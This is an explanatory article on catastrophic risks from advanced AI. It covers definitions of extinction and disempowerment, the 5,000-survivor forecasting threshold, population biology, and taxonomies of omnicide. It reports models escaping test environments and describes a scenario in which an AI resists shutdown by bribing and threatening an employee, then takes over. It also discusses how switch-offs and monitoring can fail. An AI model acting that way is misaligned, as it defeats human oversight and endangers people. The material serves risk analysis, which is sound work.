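# Catastrophic outcomes from advanced AI: extinction, the loss of humanity's future, and violent seizure of power

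## What researchers count as an AI catastrophe

Researchers use "AI catastrophe" to mean a disaster on the scale of a whole society or all of humanity in which advanced artificial intelligence plays a decisive part. "Advanced AI" has no official definition, but it usually means systems that match or beat skilled people at most intellectual work and can carry out long plans with little supervision. A system far better than people at nearly everything is called a superintelligence. Researchers worry about several disasters that have little in common, as three imagined cases show.

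A terrorist group uses an AI system to design a virus that kills everyone except about 4,000 people on a handful of remote islands. The survivors have tools, seeds and a few libraries.

In another scenario, nobody is killed. AI systems run the factories, courts and public budgets well enough that people are healthy, housed and rarely bored. People still hold elections, but their votes change nothing important, and nobody can ever take the decisions back from the AI systems.

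In another scenario, the head of an elected government replaces the army with AI-run drones that obey nobody else, dissolves parliament and cancels all further elections. The drones carry out every order correctly. Thousands of people die in the fighting, and constant surveillance then makes revolt hopeless.

The virus is a catastrophe because it kills so many people. It would even count as human extinction in the main forecasting studies, which define extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. In the comfortable world, AI kills no one, but humanity has lost its say over its own future, which researchers call permanent disempowerment. After the coup, a human is still in charge, but everyone else has lost political power to one person who had no right to it and whom they cannot remove.

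### What people lose, and whether they can get it back

Researchers mostly classify AI catastrophes by what people lose and whether they could ever recover it. People could lose their lives, their control over events, or the future they might have had.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified dangers by how many people they affect and whether the harm is "endurable" or "terminal". People can recover from endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while terminal harm annihilates its victims or cripples them permanently. In his example, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, though it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. A repressive world government that nobody could ever remove would be terminal for humanity.

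In this tradition, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of good futures still open to people and their descendants. Extinction does this, and so can a permanent loss that people survive. A comfortable world without human choice therefore counts as an existential catastrophe for anyone who thinks such a future is drastically worse. Whether it is worse is a value judgement that measurement can't settle.

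*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers separately whether humans survive, whether they keep enough knowledge and organization to sustain or rebuild a civilization, and whether they keep meaningful influence over its direction. Each can fail without the others, so deaths alone are a poor measure of severity. The 4,000 islanders have suffered the worst mortality in history, but humanity still has a future if their descendants rebuild, while the healthy citizens of the comfortable world have no such prospect.

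Sienicki and Sienicki also put the point as arithmetic. Let *C* be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, and let *Q* be the probability that humanity, once *C* has happened, still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Then

$$P(\text{existential}) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(\text{existential without } C)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* has a probability of 10% and *Q* is 90%. The first term is then 1%, a tenth of the probability of the catastrophe, so a forecaster's view of recovery can matter as much as their view of the disaster. The second term covers cases like the comfortable world, where people gradually lose power without any disaster. Forecasters who consider only disasters implicitly set this term to zero.

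Permanence is hard to establish. A society that has failed to recover after a century may still recover in the next one, and an estimate that recovery is unlikely could be wrong. The same difficulty arises in research on loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February, uses that phrase for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme on the difference between these two cases, because an emergency response is still useful where control can be regained. Even if control cannot be regained, people might survive in a dystopia or on the margins of a world run by AI systems.

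### Causes and outcomes

Much confusion in public argument about AI catastrophes comes from mixing up their outcomes with their causes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes four sources of danger: malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue" AI systems that escape human control. Each source can lead to more than one kind of outcome.

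The best-known worry is rogue systems, which would arise from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and training can produce goals they didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

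In an AI takeover, AI systems seize decisive power against the will of humans, with or without force. According to the report, to take over, a misaligned system would also need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gave it the access and opportunity to do so.

An AI takeover could have different outcomes. Bostrom's list includes a badly programmed superintelligence twice, once as a cause of extinction and once as a cause of permanent loss. In the first entry, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing them in the process. In the second, it takes over and imposes its faulty goals on a civilization that continues but realizes only a small part of what it could have been.

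Deliberate misuse can likewise lead to different kinds of catastrophe. Terrorists might use AI to build a pathogen, and a government might use it for censorship and surveillance extensive enough to concentrate power irreversibly. Hendrycks and colleagues classify both as malicious use. Perfect alignment would not protect against such misuse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with human-level ability across the board. If such a system gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, a group or a single person could use it to dominate the world. The president in the example above needs machines that do exactly what he intends, so solving the technical problem of alignment alone would make his coup easier.

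Accidents are less dramatic and perhaps harder to rule out. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI developers with the organizations that ran Chernobyl and the Challenger shuttle, and point out that a developer could leak a dangerous system by mistake or lose it to thieves. The consequences would depend on who obtained the system.

Competition between companies could cause a catastrophe even if nobody intends harm and no single machine malfunctions. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a fictional scenario in which companies automate their management because slower rivals go out of business. The automated firms come to trade mainly with one another, until mines, factories and freight lines form a closed loop that runs without people. By the time anyone is sure that the loop is consuming farmland, drinking water and breathable air, people depend on it for their basic needs. The best remaining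 outcome is that they shut it down and endure decades of hardship, and the worst is that they die. A smaller precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market within minutes. No single firm was responsible, and in that case people could step in and reverse the damage.

Because of this separation, proving that a cause exists does not prove any particular outcome. A model breaking out of a test environment is good evidence that models can act against their developers' wishes, but it doesn't show whether such a model could hold power, kill large numbers of people or prevent a recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step from the first failure to the permanent ending needs its own argument.

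### The subject reaches the public

Until 2026 such distinctions interested few people outside the field. Two things changed that, and the first was the technology. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that within about a year AI systems had made large gains in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research. An OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, impressed people well beyond the industry. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In one case the target was Hugging Face's infrastructure, which belongs to another AI company. As recently as February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described such abilities as rudimentary and confined to particular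 laboratory settings.

In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The head of Anthropic's alignment science team publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views in a few days. A very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million.

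Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that the argument had improved in the meantime. Americans had by then turned against the industry's data centers, with at least 71% opposing a local one in two polls, and this hostility made them more willing to listen. Lichtenberg also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience isn't evidence for or against a claim. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives more weight to the summer's events, including the Hugging Face attack and the mathematics, and adds that fear sells. The two accounts are largely compatible. Some observers saw the Anthropic statement as fear marketing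 ahead of the company's sale of shares, although researchers had been voicing the same worry for years.

P(doom) is insiders' shorthand for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term has no agreed definition or time limit. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people who quote a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Two people who both say 10% may therefore expect very different futures, and two who say 5% and 30% may hold the same view of the future but disagree about whether to count a world where people live comfortably without being in control. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board, was more precise than most. He wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence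 if developers build it without more robust alignment, and that most people "could" die if that happens.

### How the catalogue grew

The fear of an AI catastrophe is much older than the technology. Critch and Russell trace it to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good. In 1960, Wiener worried about whether the purpose put into a machine would match what people really wanted. In 1966, Good added the danger of machines that rapidly improve themselves.

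Bostrom's 2002 paper turned such warnings into a classification with four classes defined by outcome, and AI was one danger among many. A "bang" is sudden extinction. In a "crunch", humanity survives but never develops into posthumanity, his term for a civilization of greatly enhanced beings. A "shriek" is a posthuman world that realizes only a narrow band of what would have been desirable. A "whimper" is a slow, irrevocable drift away from everything people value. He counted as a shriek the case where a small group controls the first superintelligence and picks its goals, which is close to what researchers now call an AI-enabled coup. He later revised the definition and the classes in *Existential Risk*.

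The catalogues of the 2020s focus on AI and mostly sort harms by cause. Critch and Russell sort them by who is accountable, using a series of yes-or-no questions (did a unified group create the technology, did it expect a large impact, did it anticipate harm, did it intend harm, was it a state?) that assigns every society-scale harm to one of six types. The questions are designed to cover every case, but Critch and Russell note that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would do that too. A scheme is useful if it exposes dangers that people had missed, and theirs drew attention to harm that no single actor causes. By 2024 there were enough such schemes for *The AI risk repository* to review and catalogue them.

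*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, and classifies them by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, an AI system, or nobody. Following a rule from criminal law, it counts a war as intentional if someone started it to kill some people and it ended up killing nearly everyone. This narrow scope suits the paper's aim of answering sceptics who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, but it excludes futures in which people live comfortably after humanity has lost its potential, and coups that leave most people alive.

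In 2025, several other researchers described a gradual disempowerment in which people cede the economy, politics and culture to AI systems step by step, with no sudden seizure of power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two of these accounts and judges their forecasts rather unlikely because of what they leave out. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), written for emergency planners, treats loss of control and concentration of power as separate classes of crisis. For concentration of power, it considers whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor has the authority to use AI for that purpose, and whether a human still has to approve the decisive action.

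## Extinction and the threshold of 5,000 survivors

If an engineered virus left only 4,000 islanders alive, humanity would count as extinct under the threshold of 5,000 survivors that researchers set in 2022. That year the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate those predictions are, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 169 people forecast the chances of various disasters from June through October and tried, with little success, to change one another's minds. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

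The organizers asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and about extinction. For extinction, they asked how likely AI was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts. The choice of definition makes a large difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gives a catastrophe from any cause a 20% chance by 2100 and extinction 6%.

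Neither Hadshar nor the institute's announcement explains why the threshold is 5,000 survivors rather than zero. A threshold above zero is more practical because nobody could confirm that the last person on Earth had died, and a forecast of zero survivors would depend mostly on whether a few people in bunkers, submarines or polar stations happened to survive. But a threshold of 1,000 or 50,000 would have the same advantages, so 5,000 needs another justification, and population biology is the natural place to look for one.

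People also tend to omit the 5,000-survivor threshold when they discuss the results. Ezra Karger, the lead author, explained the 10% rule in full to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, but called the other outcome "human extinction". In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked about human extinction with no threshold. Hadshar calls the two definitions slightly different, which is fair if groups of 5,000 survivors nearly always die out, but if they usually recover, the definitions describe very different futures.

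### From 50 deaths to nobody left

Lawmakers and other forecasters use much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A 2026 forecasting panel also set its minimum at 50 deaths or a specified amount of damage. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a question about how governments would respond if AI killed more than a million people, and another, by lbiii (2024), that reuses the threshold of 5,000 survivors. Tamay (2018) used the test of 10% within five years on Metaculus before the tournament did, and related questions there ask about a 95% fall in population. *Global catastrophe* is an especially loose term. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, finds no single crisp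 definition of it, and some researchers set the minimum at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage.

For a world of about 8.3 billion people, the thresholds work out as follows.

| Threshold | Share of humanity dead | People left alive | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 0.0000006% | almost 8.3 billion | SB 53; 2026 forecasting panel |
| 1 million deaths | 0.012% | 8.299 billion | Metaculus |
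| 10% of humanity (830 million deaths) | 10% | 7.47 billion | Tamay; the 2022 tournament |
| 95% of humanity | 95% | 415 million | Metaculus |
| Fewer than 5,000 survivors | more than 99.99994% | under 5,000 | the 2022 tournament; lbiii |
| Literal extinction | 100% | nobody | everyday usage |

The tournament's two thresholds are far apart. A disaster that kills 11% of humanity counts as a catastrophe but not as extinction, and so does one that kills 99.9999% and leaves 8,300 people alive. Five thousand survivors would be one person in 1.66 million, or about six people from a city of ten million. Forecasters who picture "almost everyone" dying may have something like 99% in mind, which would leave 83 million people, roughly the population of Germany. If so, they are giving their probability for a much milder event than the one in the question.

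Many forecasters in the tournament noticed how demanding the threshold of 5,000 survivors is. Hadshar quotes one team that put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand. Antarctica alone has about 5,000 people in summer. Several teams argued that an AI would gain nothing by searching every small island and jungle village. Others replied that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of, or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of some other project, in which case remoteness would not help.

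The catastrophe test also requires the deaths to come quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* doubts that anything in recorded history would pass it. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades. The organizers left climate change out of these questions because its effects would come too slowly, according to a passage from their report quoted by a commenter at Astral Codex Ten. Very large losses can fail the test if they are spread over enough time. If 2% of the population died every year and nobody had children, 9.6% would die in any five-year period, slightly too few to count as a catastrophe. After 50 years, only 36% of the population would be left.

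### How many people a population needs

In conservation biology, a minimum viable population is the smallest population with a good chance of lasting. A complete definition gives the chance and the period, such as a 95% chance of lasting a century, and published figures differ partly because biologists choose different chances and periods. Small populations are vulnerable to inbreeding and to bad luck, such as a storm, an epidemic or a generation with very few girls. Inbreeding is harmful because most people carry some harmful gene variants that have little effect in a single copy, and when relatives have children together, a child is more likely to inherit two copies of the same variant.

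For inbreeding, a simple headcount is misleading. Biologists use the effective population size, *Nₑ*, instead: the size of an idealized population, with random mating and equal numbers of men and women, that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the headcount, since children and old people don't reproduce and some adults have far more children than others. An uneven balance of the sexes can shrink it drastically. With *M* breeding men and *F* breeding women,

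$$N_e = \frac{4MF}{M+F}$$

If the 5,000 survivors were mostly naval crews, with 4,950 men and 50 women, their effective population size would be 198, even if all of them were healthy and willing to have children.

A population loses a fraction 1/(2*Nₑ*) of its genetic diversity in each generation. If *H₀* is the diversity at the start, the amount left after *t* generations is

$$H_t = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t$$

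Over forty generations, or about a thousand years, a population with an effective size of 1,000 keeps 98% of its genetic diversity. A population with an effective size of 100 keeps 82%, and an isolated band with an effective size of 10 keeps 13%.

These figures assume that the population never grows. A small group that grows quickly loses much less genetic diversity than one that stays small. If the band of 10 doubled its effective size every generation, it would lose 5% of its diversity in the first generation, 2.5% in the second, and so on, and would keep about 90% in the long run.

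In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Rodriguez cites research tracing today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The population grew rapidly despite higher rates of Tay–Sachs disease and several other inherited conditions. Rodriguez infers that a population below the minimum viable size faces a higher risk of extinction but is not certain to die out.

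She puts the minimum for humans at 100 to 1,000 people, if the sexes are reasonably balanced. Biologists have proposed both lower and higher figures for animals in general. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin suggested an effective population size of 50 to avoid the worst inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep enough diversity for a species to adapt. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues collected published estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169 individuals, and some conservationists later recommended 5,000 adults as a general target. Curtis Flather and colleagues objected in 2011 that the estimates vary far too much, even within a single species, for any one number to serve as a rule.

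The tournament's threshold happens to match that contested target, but the match is weak support for the threshold. The conservation figures are for animals, which can't store grain, treat infections or arrange marriages with neighboring groups. On genetic grounds alone, 5,000 people of mixed ages and both sexes would probably be enough to sustain a population.

### Ancient bottlenecks

Human ancestors may have survived something comparable. People today are genetically very similar for such a widespread species, which geneticists usually attribute to a long-run effective population size of only about 10,000. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues used more than 3,000 modern genomes to reconstruct past population sizes. They concluded that the population ancestral to modern humans fell to roughly 1,280 breeding individuals about 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for more than 100,000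 years.

Other geneticists dispute the finding because different methods of inferring population history from genomes show no such crash. More recent evidence has also weakened an older theory that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano nearly wiped out humanity 74,000 years ago.

If Hu and colleagues are right, a population of that size can last for a very long time, but the bottleneck is little evidence of how likely that is. Geneticists can only sequence the descendants of populations that survived, so if ten other groups of early humans shrank to a thousand people and died out, no genome today would show it. The survivors of an ancient bottleneck had also grown up finding their own food, which few people in a modern city could do.

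### Whether scattered survivors would recover

Rodriguez considers what happens after a collapse, leaving aside how likely the collapse is. She thinks extinction within about a generation would be exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but buildings and the climate were unharmed. She calls it very unlikely if 90% died in a war that also wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

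The 5,000 line is therefore past her tipping point, even though it is 5 to 50 times her genetic minimum. At those numbers, she worries mainly about failed harvests and natural shocks. If she is right, most disasters that crossed the tournament's line would end in literal extinction, and the line would be a reasonable stand-in for it.

Rodriguez's estimate is a judgement, which she checks with a simple calculation. If each of *n* groups has a probability *q* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is *qⁿ*. If 800,000 survivors are split into 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 45%. Rodriguez thinks 90% is the most anyone should assume for a group of that size, which lowers the chance of extinction to about 1 in 5,000.

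For 5,000 people, the same formula gives very different probabilities of extinction depending on how they are grouped and how likely each group is to fail. If they live in 50 groups of 100, each with a 90% chance of failure, the probability of extinction is 0.5%. If each group's chance of failure is 99%, the probability is 61%. For five groups of 1,000, the corresponding probabilities are 59% and 95%. Nobody has measured these failure rates, and a group of 100 is presumably more fragile than a group of 1,000, so scattering has drawbacks as well as benefits.

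Independence is the other weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Suppose there is a probability *c* that something kills every group at once. The chance of extinction is then

$$c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

and no number of separate groups can bring it below *c*. Rodriguez considers independence a fairly safe assumption for the scattered survivors of a war, because droughts, storms and outbreaks are mostly regional. It is much less safe after an attack by AI systems that are still running. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the tournament's participants thought AI the likeliest cause of extinction because it could deliberately hunt survivors down. The sceptics' point about remote villages applies here too, since an AI that wanted only to protect itself might leave harmless people alone. So the odds for the last 5,000 people depend heavily on why the others died.

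The prospects of 5,000 survivors also depend on who they are. Rodriguez describes European expeditions whose fit, trained and well-supplied members starved in places where local people lived comfortably. More than 100 men of the Franklin Expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. Losing the world's supply chains would hardly affect an uncontacted tribe, but 5,000 office workers would have to learn farming before the tinned food ran out. Rodriguez calls the time before supplies run out the grace period. For small numbers of survivors it could last years or even decades, because they would have far more food and equipment than they could use and would be limited mainly by spoilage.

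Survivors in very small bands would also need to find one another. With 800,000 people spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, Rodriguez calculates that a band would need to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. With 5,000 people there would be 500 such bands, each with roughly 300,000 square kilometres to itself, about the size of Italy. Oceans and mountains would make meeting harder. Radios and signal fires would help, as would roads, rivers and abandoned cities, where survivors would gather. Fear of infection might keep the bands apart for years. Rodriguez says she spent about an hour on whether survivors would meet, so her confidence that 800,000 people would do so deserves only modest weight.

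Research on island refuges is more encouraging, though it mostly concerns larger populations. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have ranked island states by how well they could survive an extreme pandemic, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland ranked highest. New Zealand has more than five million people. If just one in a thousand of them survived, the total would exceed the tournament's threshold of 5,000 even if no one survived elsewhere. Islands offer less protection against a danger that can deliberately cross water.

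Forecasters on Metaculus think extinction after a population collapse is more likely than Rodriguez does. In Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* (2021), 44 people gave a combined estimate of 29%, and at another time the figure was 22%. Both figures are far from "very unlikely", even though 400 million people is 500 times as many as in Rodriguez's worst case. However, the two estimates are for different questions, because Rodriguez assumes that the killing has stopped, while the Metaculus forecasters had to consider that whatever reduced the population might still be killing people.

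If people do survive, Metaculus users expect a slow recovery. They estimate in *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020) that getting back above one billion would take 1,300 years, which implies growth of about 0.18% a year. At that rate, 5,000 people would need about 8,000 years to reach today's population, and at 1% a year they would need about 1,400. These forecasts come from a few dozen people, and nobody alive today will see them tested. Regaining the population would also not guarantee regaining the science or the institutions.

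### Where the count and the prospects disagree

The threshold works well as a measure of near-total death by a fixed date, because a plain number leaves little room for argument afterwards and forecasters don't need a theory of recovery to use it. But it is a poor measure when a population's size doesn't reliably indicate its prospects.

Under the tournament's definition, humanity would not be extinct if 6,000 people survived a disaster, even if they were slowly dying of radiation sickness and hunger. If the disaster struck in 2098 and their number fell by 5% a year, it would not drop below 5,000 until 2102, so the forecast for 2100 would resolve as "no extinction".

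The 4,000 islanders would count as extinct even if they were healthy and their number grew by 1% a year, which would bring them back above 5,000 in 23 years. A rule that considered how long the population stayed low would handle this case better. Jhrosenberg explains that, for a later project, the institute counted a population below one million as an unrecoverable collapse only if it stayed below that level for a million years.

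A sterile population is a harder case. If an engineered virus made every human permanently infertile in 2040 but killed nobody, billions of people could still be alive in 2100, the youngest about 60, and the extinction question would resolve as "no". The 10% test would not be met for decades either, until the remaining people were old enough to die in large numbers. Yet unless someone found a cure or another way to produce children, the virus would eventually cause human extinction.

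The tournament also had to define "human" for its questions about when humanity will end and how many people are still to be born. Williams counts a creature as human if it is biological and would meet at least one of three tests. It must descend from the humans of 2022 through a chain of live births, be able to have viable offspring with them, or be recognized as *Homo* by at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors. A digital copy of a person's mind would not count because it is not biological. A child whom machines raised from a frozen embryo could count, even if no human had been alive for centuries.

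Suppose AI systems have taken over the planet and keep 10,000 humans in a reserve, well fed and free of disease, while controlling how many children are born. This population is twice the threshold and could last indefinitely if the systems continued to maintain it. If they halved it to save space, the forecasting question would come close to resolving as extinction, but the people in the reserve would have had no more control over their future before the reduction than after it.

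## How AI could kill nearly everyone

Critch and Tsimerman sort omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans, into five classes and illustrate each with a story. A disaster that fits more than one class goes in the first it matches, in this order: nobody, states, institutions, individuals and AI systems. For example, if a war between states drove a company to release a pathogen, the deaths would count under states. The classes cover every possible omnicide, but they leave out ways humanity could end without anyone being killed, such as mass infertility.

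### Five stories

In the story of unintentional omnicide, robots gain legal rights, take over almost all paid work and become the economy's main customers. Solar panels that power machines then earn more than crops, so panels replace fields. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines also rises. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to stop this. Machines deliberately kill those who revolt, and most of the others starve within a few years. The omnicide still counts as unintentional because the killings don't cause the famine.

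Automation also leads to conflict between states. Countries that can mine, build and farm with machines need less trade, so they have less to lose from a war. They post millions of drones on their borders, with fixed rules that make them retaliate too readily. Leaders tighten the rules to look tough and can't relax them without looking weak. One small violation triggers a counterattack that crosses the other side's next threshold for retaliation, and the machines keep fighting while the people behind them die out.

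The example for institutions is a robotics company whose machines can mine, manufacture and fight. Its staff come to trust the company more than their government. After foreign drones spy on one of its sites, the company strikes back without permission. Its own government then attacks it, and similar civil wars break out elsewhere. Another company, desperate, releases a pathogen for which only its employees have a vaccine, and tries to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails, and most humans die within months.

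The individuals want humanity gone, some to punish it for past crimes, others to end suffering or to feel powerful. Their plan has many steps and would normally fail at one of them, so they and their AI systems rehearse it in realistic simulated worlds until they have removed the weak points, and then carry it out.

In the scenario where an AI kills on its own initiative, it begins as a system for making social media posts. Its developers trained it to imitate people, and it has picked up something like their wish to survive. It realizes that the developers could switch it off, so it bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a copy of a far more capable system. The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humans side with them and help them win a world war. The survivors live pleasantly for a while, but once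 the machines have an economy that runs without people, they start using up living things, including humans, as fuel and building material.

In each story, Critch and Tsimerman mostly describe how the trouble starts and say much less about how it kills the last few people. They finish the drone war in one sentence, without explaining why it would kill villagers in Samoa or the upper Amazon, and they are about as brief on the terrorists' attack. They explain the ending only for the machine economy and the AI takeover, and they give nearly the same reason for both, which is that machines that no longer need people use up the land and living things that people depend on. Their definition of omnicide requires the deaths of only "almost all" humans, so anyone who predicts literal extinction also has to explain how the remaining people die.

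### Three chances to stop it

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats extinction as a process that people have three chances to stop. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, and response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Humanity has some resilience because people live almost everywhere, some are out of contact for months at a time, and some have several years of food stored.

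Except for natural dangers such as asteroids, how prevention fails depends on how many people it takes to cause the harm and whether they foresaw or wanted it. Harm caused by a small group is an unseen risk if they didn't foresee it, an accident if they foresaw it but didn't want it, and a malicious risk if they wanted it. When it takes huge numbers of people to cause the harm, the matching terms are latent, commons and conflict risks. In a commons risk, people know about the damage but carry on because they can't coordinate to stop.

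Attempts to respond to a catastrophe fail if the harm is already worldwide when people could first react (a large risk), if it grows enormously in very few steps (leverage), or if it spreads through many smaller steps that people fail to interrupt (cascading). Cascades are the easiest to fight because there is time to act between the first damage and the worst of it. They are harder to fight if people can't cooperate, don't recognize the danger, or face something much faster than they are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect more cascades as automation removes humans from more large systems.

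The last layer is the hardest to get through. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three ways a danger could reach every last person. It could be everywhere at once, like a toxin throughout the atmosphere (a ubiquity risk), people could carry it with them, as they carry a virus (a vector risk), or a deliberate agent could look for them (an agency risk). They consider it too unlikely that any other danger would reach everyone by chance. A danger can also cause extinction indirectly, by ruining the environment that survivors need (a habitat risk) or by removing some ability that a society needs to last (a capability risk).

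Their own AI example is a system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives. In their scheme, this is an unseen risk that scales by leverage and ends as an agency risk. Critch and Tsimerman's stories fit the scheme roughly as follows.

| Story | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine economy | commons | cascading | habitat |
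| Drone war between states | conflict | cascading | no explanation |
| Company with a pathogen | malicious | cascading | vector |
| Terrorists with AI assistants | malicious | large | agency |
| Takeover by AI systems | unseen | leverage | agency and habitat |

The model also has some simple mathematics. Let *c* be the probability that a danger causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that a global catastrophe goes on to cause extinction. The probability of extinction is

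$$p = c \cdot g \cdot e$$

Suppose *c* is 20%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 1%. Then *p* is 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves *p*, so cutting *e* from 1% to 0.5% does as much good as cutting *c* from 20% to 10%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to look for the factor they can halve the most times with their budget. Because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out, planners with a large budget usually do the most good by spreading it over all three.

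In arguments about AI, most of the disagreement is about *e*. A value of 1% might be reasonable for a pandemic that spreads without anyone's help. An intelligent agent looking for survivors could anticipate where they would hide and what they would try. If that raised *e* to 50%, the probability of extinction would be 5%, fifty times higher, even though the catastrophe was no more likely to start or spread.

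### Barriers that fail together

The formula is correct even if the layers depend on one another, as long as *g* is estimated for a world where prevention has already failed and *e* for one where response has failed too. Figures from calmer conditions will be too low if the same cause weakens several defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled such interactions.

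Sienicki and Sienicki describe six barriers between a misaligned AI and an existential outcome. Developers try to align the system, test it for dangerous abilities and restrict what it can reach. Companies and governments decide whether anyone may deploy it. Operators can intervene when something goes wrong, and if they fail, survivors may still preserve or rebuild what they need.

If the six barriers were independent and each had a 10% chance of failing, all of them would fail together one time in a million. Adding a 1% chance of a common cause that disables them all would raise the probability of total failure to slightly above 1%, ten thousand times higher. As examples of common causes, Sienicki and Sienicki mention safety checks that rely on the same model, data source or mistaken assumption. A company that uses one copy of an AI model to test, monitor and approve the work of another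 has a similar weakness.

Some dangers bypass safeguards. Alignment does not stop a terrorist whose AI follows instructions perfectly. Testing may reveal a danger, but the company may deploy the system anyway because it expects its rivals to deploy theirs. Restrictions can fail even if the AI never escapes, because operators may give it broad access for convenience.

Switching the system off is the intervention most people think of. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this a practical safeguard for a model that runs on known machines. It is less useful if copies run in several countries, if hospitals and power grids can't function without the system, or if people and other software have already acted on its output. Damage can also slow repairs. When communications fail, emergency crews can't coordinate, so communications stay down longer.

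A breakdown of this kind could be very deadly, but it would do the least harm to people who depend least on modern infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki cite simulations in which failures cascade through linked networks, but say these don't establish a route to extinction.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, looked for a way AI could kill everyone in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical of the danger. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They counted only literal extinction, and studied whether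 an AI could cause it through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, leaving aside whether it would try.

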